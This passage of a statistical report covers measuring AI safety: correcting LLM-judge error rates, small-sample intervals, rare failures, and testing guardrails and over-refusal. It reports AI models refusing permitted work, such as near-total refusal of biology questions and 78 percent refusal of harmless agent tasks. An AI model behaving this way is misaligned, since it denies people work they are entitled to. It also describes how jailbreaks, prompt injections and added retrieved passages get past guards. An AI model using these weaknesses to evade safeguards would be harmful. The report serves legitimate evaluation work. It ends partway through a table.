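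Human disagreement limits how closely a judge can match people's labels. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that, on 80 examples balanced between safe and unsafe, two language models agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. This is a reasonable argument for using the models in place of one more person, but it doesn't show that the models are right, since a confident tone in an output may mislead both the models and the people.

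Collecting more labels can correct careless mistakes, and experts can settle questions of fact, such as whether a set of instructions would work. If a policy is written clearly, people can judge whether a text breaks it. Two labelers with opposite views on political advertising should both conclude that the library email breaks OpenAI's rules and complies with Anthropic's. Without a policy, each would apply their own opinion, and the majority vote would mostly reflect which opinion was more common among the people hired. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings remain the standard where a judgment depends on values, as in safety. But labeling by experts can't settle whether a chatbot should give investment advice at all, so the developer has to decide that and write it down.

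When labelers still disagree about some replies, a tester can report a range instead of forcing a verdict. If 50 of 1,000 replies clearly break the policy and labelers disagree about another 40, the unsafe-completion rate is between 5 and 9 percent, depending on how the policy treats partial help.

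## How should a rate be corrected for judge error and small samples?

A tester can get a usable rate from an imperfect judge if somebody has measured how often the judge is wrong. The correction takes one line of algebra, but it adds to the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few hundred or a few thousand replies.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let a be the true share of unsafe replies. The judge flags some of the unsafe replies, at its true positive rate (TPR), and some of the safe ones, at its false positive rate (FPR). On average, the share of all replies that it flags is therefore

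observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Solving for a gives

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Suppose a judge flags 60 of 1,000 replies, or 6 percent. It catches 90 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2 percent, which is about a fifth of the uncorrected rate. So roughly 12 of the 1,000 replies are unsafe. The judge caught about 11 of them and wrongly flagged about 49 safe ones.

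When the true rate is this low, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on the judge's false positive rate. If the false positive rate were 4 percent instead of 5, the corrected rate would be 2.3 percent, and if it were 6 percent, the corrected rate would be zero. The true positive rate matters much less, since lowering it from 90 to 70 percent only raises the corrected rate from 1.2 to 1.5 percent. The difference arises because there are 988 safe replies, so each extra percentage point of false positives adds about ten flags, while there are only 12 unsafe replies for the judge to miss.

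*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. If the true share is 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the detections false. Pinterest therefore writes its labeling prompts mainly to avoid false positives. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

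The formula can also give a negative number. If the judge in the example had flagged only 40 replies, the corrected rate would be −1.2 percent, because the judge would have flagged fewer replies than its false positive rate alone predicts. A slightly negative result is usually due to chance, and the tester can report it as zero with an upper limit. A strongly negative result suggests that the correction uses too high a false positive rate, because the judge makes fewer false alarms on the test replies than on the replies used to measure its error rates. When averaging over many categories of harm, it is better to keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero raises the average.

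If the judge's true and false positive rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. The judge then flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate, so no correction can recover the true rate of unsafe replies from its verdicts.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Testers have to estimate a judge's error rates from replies that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. It is based on the variance

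[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − a)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + a² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of replies in the test, m₀ the number of labeled safe replies and m₁ the number of labeled unsafe ones. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty from the test itself, from the false positive rate and from the true positive rate. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² makes the interval much wider for a weak judge. Lee and colleagues also adjust the inputs slightly so that the interval works with few labels.

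With 1,000 test replies, 200 labeled safe replies and 200 labeled unsafe ones, the 95 percent interval in the example runs from 0 to 4.8 percent. So the system might be almost perfectly safe, or it might fail nearly as often as the raw rate of 6 percent. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the judge's false positive rate. Even with unlimited test replies, the upper end would fall only to 4.2 percent. Labeling 2,000 safe replies instead of 200 would lower it to 3.4 percent.

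Lee and colleagues checked their interval in 10,000 simulated tests for each of 21 true rates, using a judge that was right 90 percent of the time on one kind of answer and 70 percent on the other. The interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, as intended. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

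### How to use a limited number of human labels

Since the two error rates don't matter equally, a tester shouldn't label equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ [(1 − observed) / observed] × √[FPR / (1 − TPR)]

In the example, this comes to about 11 safe replies for every unsafe one. With 400 labels, the tester would use about 367 safe replies and 33 unsafe ones, which would lower the upper end of the interval from 4.8 to 4.3 percent. The tester doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of, say, ten replies of each kind. Ten safe replies can't give a good estimate of a false positive rate near 5 percent, so a larger pilot seems sensible for safety tests.

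A tester could also ignore the judge and use the 400 human labels on a random sample of the test replies. At a true rate of about 1.2 percent, people would find around five unsafe replies, which gives an interval of 0.4 to 2.9 percent, much narrower than the interval based on the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is better, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of replies. If a judge is right 95 percent of the time on both safe and unsafe replies, then by their formula, using the judge is better only when the true rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. Many safety tests of leading models produce rates below that range. Even on a benchmark where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

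The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labeled replies and the test replies. The share of unsafe replies can differ between the two sets, so testers can label extra unsafe examples, as they often do. But a judge may make more mistakes on long replies, or on the strange text that models produce under attack. If the judge's false positive rate were 2 percent on the labeled replies and 5 percent on the test replies, the corrected rate in the example would be 4.5 percent when it should be 1.2 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group's rate, and then combining the results.

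### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error directly. People label a random sample of replies that the judge has also graded. The tester then calculates

a = judge's rate on the test replies − (judge's rate on the labeled replies − people's rate on the labeled replies)

Suppose the judge flags 6 percent of 1,000 test replies. In a separate random sample of 400, it flags 24 (6 percent) and people find 5 unsafe (1.25 percent). The judge's rate is 4.75 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the test is 6 − 4.75, or 1.25 percent.

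Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labeled sample is random and both samples are large. They also recommend a refined version, PPI++, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human labels poorly. The refinement matters at low rates. In the example, the margin of error is about 2.6 points with the basic method, 1.1 points with the 400 human labels alone and 1.0 points with PPI++. Adding the judge therefore makes the estimate less precise with the basic method and only slightly more precise with PPI++.

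Prediction-powered inference fails if the labeled replies aren't representative. Suppose the tester had deliberately chosen 200 safe and 200 unsafe replies. The judge would flag 47.5 percent of them, 2.5 points fewer than people would, and the method would add that difference to the estimate, raising it from 6 to 8.5 percent. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a random labeled sample, and Rogan-Gladen for one with extra unsafe replies.

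### When a judge treats two systems differently

Comparing two systems is harder, because a judge can be equally accurate on both and still bias the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each produce unsafe output half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's replies correctly, but the expected scores are 46 and 60 percent. The error rates in the table below follow from their figures, and the last two rows apply the Rogan-Gladen correction.

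| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 38% | 62% |

The judge flags replies from system B more readily, so it catches more of the unsafe ones but also raises more false alarms. Correcting each system's score with error rates measured on that system removes the 14-point gap between the scores, while using the average error rates for both systems widens it to 23 points. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful output, an error they rarely made with other models.

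Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler tested two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers, and had a language model judge whether each answer was correct. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). The difference between the judge's true and false positive rates was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

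Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model didn't fully solve the problem. The Rogan-Gladen interval was then more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the shared correction wrongly put Gemma about 9 points behind, even though the judge's performance on the two models didn't clearly differ. These tests measured knowledge, but the same algebra applies to safety. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, and making a weaker claim when they are high or differ a lot.

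### Intervals for small samples

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of requests. The usual 95 percent interval for a rate p based on n replies is

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For ten unsafe replies out of 200, this gives an interval of 2 to 8 percent. Since n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many replies. If many of the requests are similar, n should be the effective number of requests.

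The usual formula also works poorly for rare events. For one unsafe reply out of 200, it gives an interval from −0.5 to 1.5 percent, and for none, it gives an interval from zero to zero. An exact interval based on the binomial distribution runs from 0.01 to 2.8 percent for one unsafe reply out of 200. For ten unsafe replies, the exact interval runs from 2.4 to 9 percent, slightly higher than the interval from the usual formula.

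When two systems answer the same requests, the tester should compare them request by request. Suppose system A fails on 40 of 500 requests and system B on 25, a difference of 3 points. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 6 points, so B might be no safer. But some requests are hard for both. If both systems fail on the same 20, A alone fails on 20 others and B alone on five.

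Only these 25 requests show a difference between the systems. If the two were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these requests, and a split of 20 to five or more uneven would happen about 0.4 percent of the time (McNemar's test). The corresponding interval for the difference is 1.1 to 4.9 points, so the paired comparison provides fairly strong evidence that B is safer without requiring more requests.

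Fiedler also keeps the pairs together, but by bootstrapping. A program repeatedly draws a new set of requests at random from the original set, takes both systems' replies to each, and recalculates the difference. The spread of these differences gives the interval. If the program also redraws the labeled replies each time, the interval includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so the method is useful for corrected rates.

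### What zero failures show

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the upper limit

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". With no failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, and with none in 3,000, about 0.1 percent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as a classic discussion of the problem, which also arises in clinical trials when a drug has caused no serious side effects so far. At 90 percent confidence, the limit is about 2.3/n. *SignalCount* (2026) uses this limit in a tool that estimates how many records match a description, so the tool can display "fewer than" some number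 instead of zero. Safety reports could also give an upper limit instead of a rate of zero.

A perfect score on 520 requests can't reliably distinguish one very low failure rate from another, but it can show that a common failure has become less common. By Kaur's formula, a system that fails 0.5 percent of the time is about 14 times as likely to get a perfect score as one that fails 1 percent of the time.

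The rule of three requires an accurate value of n, which published results don't always provide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how leading developers report results at or near zero. It points out that "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't rule out failures, since four failures in 1,000 round to 0 percent. Some developers also count tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts, and attempts at the same task aren't independent trials.

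The upper limit also has to account for unsafe replies that the judge misses. If a judge flags none of 1,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent for the share of replies it would flag. To get an upper limit for the share that are unsafe, the tester has to divide by the judge's true positive rate. The result is 0.33 percent for a judge that catches 90 percent of unsafe replies and 1.5 percent for one that catches 20 percent. If nobody has measured the true positive rate, the test gives no upper limit, because a judge that never flags anything would produce the same result. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, reaches the same conclusion about a judge that reports zero failures.

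### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures would be serious even if they happened once in ten million conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues have new OpenAI models continue real conversations to forecast how often the models will misbehave. They note that a test with a million conversations would probably miss a failure this rare. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is only about 9.5 percent, and a 95 percent chance would take about 30 million conversations. But if people had 100 million conversations with the model after its release, the failure would happen about ten times.

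A failure may also have to appear more than once before anyone recognises it. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 in about 700,000 sampled items. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in at least 0.00286 percent of cases, or about one in 35,000. The rule of three would give one in 233,000, but it applies to a single known kind of failure that the judge never misses.

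Testing more conversations soon becomes impractical, so a tester may want to sample more heavily where failures are likely. Suppose a developer has a million conversations and a classifier marks 10,000 of them as risky. People label 1,000 of the risky conversations and find 50 unsafe ones, then label 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one. The raw share, 51 out of 2,000, is 2.6 percent. This is far too high because risky conversations make up half of the sample but only 1 percent of the total. To correct it, the developer weights each unsafe conversation by the number of conversations it represents, which is 10 in the risky group and 990 in the other. The estimated total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,490 unsafe conversations, or about 0.15 percent.

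Two thirds of this total comes from one conversation. If the labelers hadn't happened to find it, the estimate would have been 0.05 percent. Oversampling therefore works best when the classifier detects most of the dangerous cases. If it misses many of them, the developer still needs a large sample of the conversations it classifies as safe.

Dobi and colleagues use this approach at Pinterest every day, but give each item a risk score instead of sorting items into two groups. For the same number of labels, their samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based only on how often people viewed each item. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score as well as views made the interval about 46 percent narrower. Using the fourth power of the score concentrates the sample more on risky items. But it made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because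 a few low-risk items had such large weights that they dominated the result.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the replies to a single request. They collect replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful text more often, then weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered one. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Sampling from the original model would have taken 10 to 20 times as many replies for similar accuracy.

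Their method needs access to the model's internals and relies on a judge. At rates this low, if the judge raises even one false alarm per thousand replies, false alarms would outnumber real failures ten to one. Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes in wording can make a harmful reply hundreds of times more or less likely, so an accurate estimate for one request may not hold for another. Weighting also can't reveal failures that are missing from the available conversations. For example, Williams and colleagues point out that a model with new abilities may fail in ways that conversations with older models would never trigger.

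## What do tests of guards and whole systems show?

There are two ways to test a guard. A tester can give it texts that people have labeled harmful or harmless and count how many it sorts correctly. Or the tester can send requests to a complete chatbot with and without the guard and compare the outputs. Testing the guard alone takes less work, because nobody has to run a chatbot or judge its replies. But it doesn't show how much safer the guard makes the chatbot. Even a very accurate guard doesn't make the chatbot safer if the model already refuses every request that the guard catches.

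### Guards tested alone

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards from Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and other developers on 1,445 requests. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, including jailbreak prompts posted online in 2022 and 2023. The other 145 were new, and many of them put a harmful aim in an ordinary professional setting. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classified 91 percent of the public requests correctly but only 34 percent of the new ones. All nine guards for which Young gives both figures did worse on the new requests, by 6.5 to 57 percentage points.

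Some of this drop comes from the mix of requests. About 500 of the 1,300 public requests are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that let everything through would score 38 percent on the public set and 7 percent on the new one. The last two columns below leave out the harmless requests. They give ranges calculated from Young's totals, because the totals don't show how each guard handled the ten harmless new requests.

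| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public requests caught | Harmful new requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 85% | 47% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57% | 30% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56% | 50% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The two strongest guards in the table show a real and large drop in accuracy. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful requests in both sets, so its 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different proportions of harmful and harmless requests in the two sets. Young recommends choosing guards by how little their accuracy drops on new requests. That would favour Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which dropped least but caught only half of the harmful requests in either set.

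The strong guards may have done well on the public requests because their developers trained them on those requests. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this, since the new requests also differ in style and were designed to be hard. There are only 145 new requests, so the margin of error is about 8 points. Some labels are also debatable. One new request, which Young presents as an example of hidden malicious intent, asks what security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). A security trainer might ask the same thing. Some apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about policy, as with NodeSyn's guard results.

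Testing a guard alone also doesn't show what a chatbot would do when the guard gives no usable answer. Of the harmful requests, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B got half wrong but labeled only 12.5 percent safe. For most of the other errors, it presumably gave no verdict that Young's software could read. In 11 percent of cases it wrote a conversational reply to the request instead of classifying it, and Nvidia's guard did so in 14 percent. These requests would get through unless the system blocked every request for which it couldn't read a verdict.

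Accuracy is a poor way to rank guards because it depends on the share of harmful requests in the test. Young found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the 8-billion version, and suggests that smaller guards may generalise better. But the small version scored higher because almost two thirds of the test requests were harmful. It wrongly flagged 36 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 3 percent for the large one. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the large version would be right 97 percent of the time and the small one 64 percent.

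The accuracy of some guards also depends on the instructions that accompany a request. Young tried seven sets of instructions on five guards. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 49 to 69 percent, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one percentage point. A published score for a guard like ShieldGemma therefore applies only to the instructions the tester used.

Public test sets for guards become saturated, as those for models do. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the guard benchmark WildGuardTest for this reason when it revised its Decision Index, a ranking of models that make classification decisions.

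### Adding documents to the request

Before answering, many chatbots look up documents and add the passages they find to the user's question. Depending on the operator's setup, the guard may check the question alone or the question with the passages.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding retrieved passages to a request changes a guard's verdict. Five guards each judged 6,795 harmful requests, first without and then with five relevant passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed 10.9 percent of the verdicts on average. In 72 percent of those changes, the guard missed a harmful request that it had caught without the passages, and in the rest it caught one that it had missed. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24 percent of the requests. About nine in ten of its changes were new misses, so the share of harmful requests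 that it missed rose by about 19 percentage points.

The effect was similar when the guards checked outputs. Adding the passages changed 8.4 percent of the guards' verdicts on about 54,000 replies from eight models. The researchers labeled 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64 percent had gone from right to wrong.

Length alone doesn't seem to explain the changes, because one passage had almost as much effect as ten. Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts, though for most guards they did so less often than relevant passages. Asking the guards to reason longer didn't help much, and neither did telling them about the added context.

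Given these results, it is risky to apply a guard's published accuracy to a chatbot that works with documents, or to assume that a guard that does well on requests will also do well on replies. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B, which She and colleagues used as a guard, was the second most stable of the five guards on requests but the least stable on replies. An operator can hide the passages from the guard, but then the guard can't catch harmful material in them.

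### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a guard catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the guard catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. So only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 percent, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, about 99 percent of the same guard's alarms would be correct.

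Catching more harmful requests would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the guard caught all 100, the share would be only 9.1 percent. Lowering the false positive rate from 1 to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 49 percent. Confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 harmless requests without a false alarm, by the rule of three.

The same arithmetic applies to the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. If they triggered in 4 percent of sessions and one session in 1,000 were harmful, at least 39 of every 40 sessions that triggered them would be harmless. The real share of harmful sessions may be higher or lower, but it would have to be very high for most triggers to be correct.

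### Over-refusal on special sets and in ordinary use

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process (stop a program). Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 requests that pairs harmless ones of this kind with similar ones that are unsafe. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 requests, both harmless and toxic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a small release with 150 requests of each kind, where a program scores the replies by looking for refusal phrases.

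Sets like XSTest help find which words or topics cause unnecessary refusals, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. Suppose that a guard wrongly flags 10 percent of requests like those in XSTest and 0.1 percent of other harmless requests, and that one in 200 of ordinary users' harmless requests resembles those in XSTest. The guard would then flag about 0.15 percent of ordinary users' harmless requests, far below the 10 percent it flags on XSTest. Two thirds of these false alarms would be on requests unlike those in XSTest, so fixing every XSTest failure would still leave most of them.

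A model can also get a perfect score on one over-refusal test and still refuse many harmless requests on another. In *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every harmless XSTest request but refused 78 percent of the harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a set of tasks that models carry out with software tools. This would show up in ordinary traffic only if enough users gave the model such tasks.

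An average over ordinary traffic can hide a group of users for whom the system barely works. Although Fable 5's safeguards affect few sessions overall, Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The model also refused about 35 percent of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. A biologist would learn more from the Vals AI result than from the average over all sessions, which is more informative for someone who uses the model for cooking. Developers can serve both users by measuring refusals on ordinary traffic separately for each subject.

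### Whole systems with and without guards

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, are a pair of guards, one for requests and one for replies, trained on synthetic examples of permitted and prohibited content. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86 percent succeeded against the model alone and 4.4 percent against the guarded system, so the guards stopped about 95 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. In a sample of production traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

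The success rates depend more on the test requests. Anthropic used synthetic text both to train and to test the guards, so the 4.4 percent success rate may be too low for attempts that people write themselves. Anthropic's 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, refused 0.05 percent of production traffic, or about 500 in a million conversations. The older figure is an increase in refusals by the whole system, equal to about 3,800 more per million conversations. The comparison suggests a large reduction in unnecessary refusals, though the two figures measure different things.

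Testers outside a company can rarely switch its guards on and off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, so sending the same requests to both would show what effect those safeguards have. However, Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

A tester can also keep every guard running but cut the connections between them. When Zhou and colleagues ran SafeShield's final check without the documents gathered earlier in the process, the check's accuracy dropped from 96.0 to 69.5 percent. The guards themselves had not changed, so testing each one separately would not have revealed this drop.

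### When a test is too small to show an effect

Khan and colleagues at Intel built a wrapper for models that operators can't retrain. The wrapper screens requests with fixed rules, adds safety instructions, marks outside text as untrusted and checks the replies. A language model proposed changes to the wrapper, and a program kept a change only if it reduced harmful output or over-refusal without clearly worsening the other.

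The first test used 25 items from each of six public benchmarks. Without the wrapper, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with none of the harmful requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the wrapper could not improve on that result. With the wrapper, it complied with 2.7 percent of them. The success rate of prompt injections dropped from 8 percent to zero with the wrapper. Across all the attacks, the unsafe rate was 1.8 percent both with and without it. In a paired comparison, the wrapper fixed three failures and caused two, so the test gives no evidence that it helped or hurt overall.

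With the wrapper, the unsafe rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 8.0 to 13.3 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. The wrapper fixed four failures and caused ten, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18 percent of the time. With 14 changed results, only a split of 12 to two or wider would be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Small tests can't detect small improvements to a system that is already fairly safe. If a guard halved the unsafe rate from 2 to 1 percent, a tester who used separate samples would need about 2,300 harmful requests with the guard and another 2,300 without it for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. A paired test may need fewer, but still many more than 25 per benchmark. Choosing requests on which the unguarded model sometimes fails would also make an improvement easier to detect.

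Khan and colleagues reached GPT-5.3-Codex through a platform with its own content filter, which blocked 21 requests without the wrapper and 19 with it. They counted these blocks as refusals, so the figure without the wrapper reflects both the model and the platform's filter.

A later round used 300 new items and six models. A revised wrapper reduced the unsafe rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percent on one model and from 10.2 to 3.6 percent on another, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.036. The other four models showed no significant change. This evidence is better but still weak, because neither p-value is below the threshold of about 0.008 that a common correction for six comparisons requires, and Khan and colleagues ran each test only once. Replies to attacks that the wrapper's rules had flagged were also not clearly more or less likely to be unsafe than replies to other attacks, so something other than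 the rules may have caused the improvement. Marking outside text as untrusted, without the rest of the wrapper, stopped every prompt injection on all six models.

### Comparing products from different developers

A comparison of complete products has to cover both harmful and harmless requests. Scale Labs pairs each adversarial request with a harmless one in its FORTRESS benchmark and publishes separate scores for risk and over-refusal. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which combines the two kinds of result in one number.

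The index draws on five evaluations. Four are based on public tests, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to check whether models still refuse harmful requests when users apply common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis justifies this weighting by the severity of the harms covered, which nearly everyone condemns. The index leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment.

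The weight given to refusals can decide which system scores higher. Suppose system A refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while system B does each 90 percent of the time. If refusals count twice as much as answers, A scores 88.7 and B scores 90. If they count four times as much, A scores 92.4 and B still scores 90. A system that refuses everything would score 67 with the lower weight and 80 with the higher one. People who run a customer service chatbot and people who worry about weapons will want different weights, so they need the two shares as well as the combined score.

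Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without safety filters. It wants to simulate how a motivated person could use each model, and such a person could leave out an open-weight model's filters. This is sensible for judging what releasing an open model makes possible, but less useful for a company that plans to run one behind a guard, because the guarded system may refuse far more than the model did in the test. For commercial models, a refusal can come from the model or from a filter, so a higher score doesn't show that the model itself had better safety training.

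Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how well safeguards hold up against attempts to misuse models for chemical and biological weapons. Its one-shot rates for chemical misuse, both from November 2026, are 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon's one-shot rate for biological misuse is 6.2 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent leakage.

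The figures can also go out of date while a product keeps the same name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology requests, which experts wrote and sorted into three levels of risk. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, results for most models hardly changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless requests to 57 percent. The harmless group includes borderline questions, so the over-refusal rate for everyday biology questions may be much lower. Reports of these rates should give the date of the test as well as the model.

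### What developers' own reports measure

In their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly test how the model handles harmful requests without the extra safeguards.

OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from difficult examples in real conversations. It introduced them because its earlier tests had become relatively saturated. For the GPT-5.6 card, it chose cases that its existing models didn't yet handle ideally. The main measure is the share of replies that don't break the relevant policy. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic, so they can't be multiplied by the number of ChatGPT conversations to estimate how many unsafe replies users receive. The choice of cases also favours newer models over older ones.

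Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, and in longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. The safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests, as the figures given earlier for Fable 5.1 also showed. These instructions compensate at least partly for the slightly worse results on single requests, so people who use the model on Claude.ai may not notice the difference.

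Some newer models make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in its coding tool Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 may just be more cautious, not better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures when tested on challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers. Greater caution alone can't explain that result, so it is stronger evidence of real progress.

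The results of testing a finished product can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI says it treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more conservatively when they use Astra. An account that sends hundreds of harmful test requests could well be assessed that way, and the tester would then measure a stricter system than the one a new user gets. Testers should report what kind of account they used and whether its treatment changed during the test.

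## Why might a test rate differ from the rate in use?

Suppose a chatbot accepts 5 percent of the harmful requests in a test. The failure rate across all users' requests will be far lower, because most people never ask for anything harmful. But that rate will include failures that the test could not have found, and the model may also behave differently outside the test.

### A sum over kinds of request

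The unsafe-completion rate in use is a sum. For each kind of request, take its share of all requests (w) and the share of those requests that get an unsafe answer (u), multiply the two, and add up the results:

rate in use = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + w₃ × u₃ + …

In an invented example, one request in 1,000 is harmful and the rest are harmless. The chatbot accepts 5 percent of the harmful requests and answers them unsafely. It also answers 0.01 percent of the harmless requests unsafely, for example by giving a dangerously low calorie target to somebody who asks for help with a diet.

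| Kind of request | Requests per 100,000 | Share answered unsafely | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 5% | 5 |
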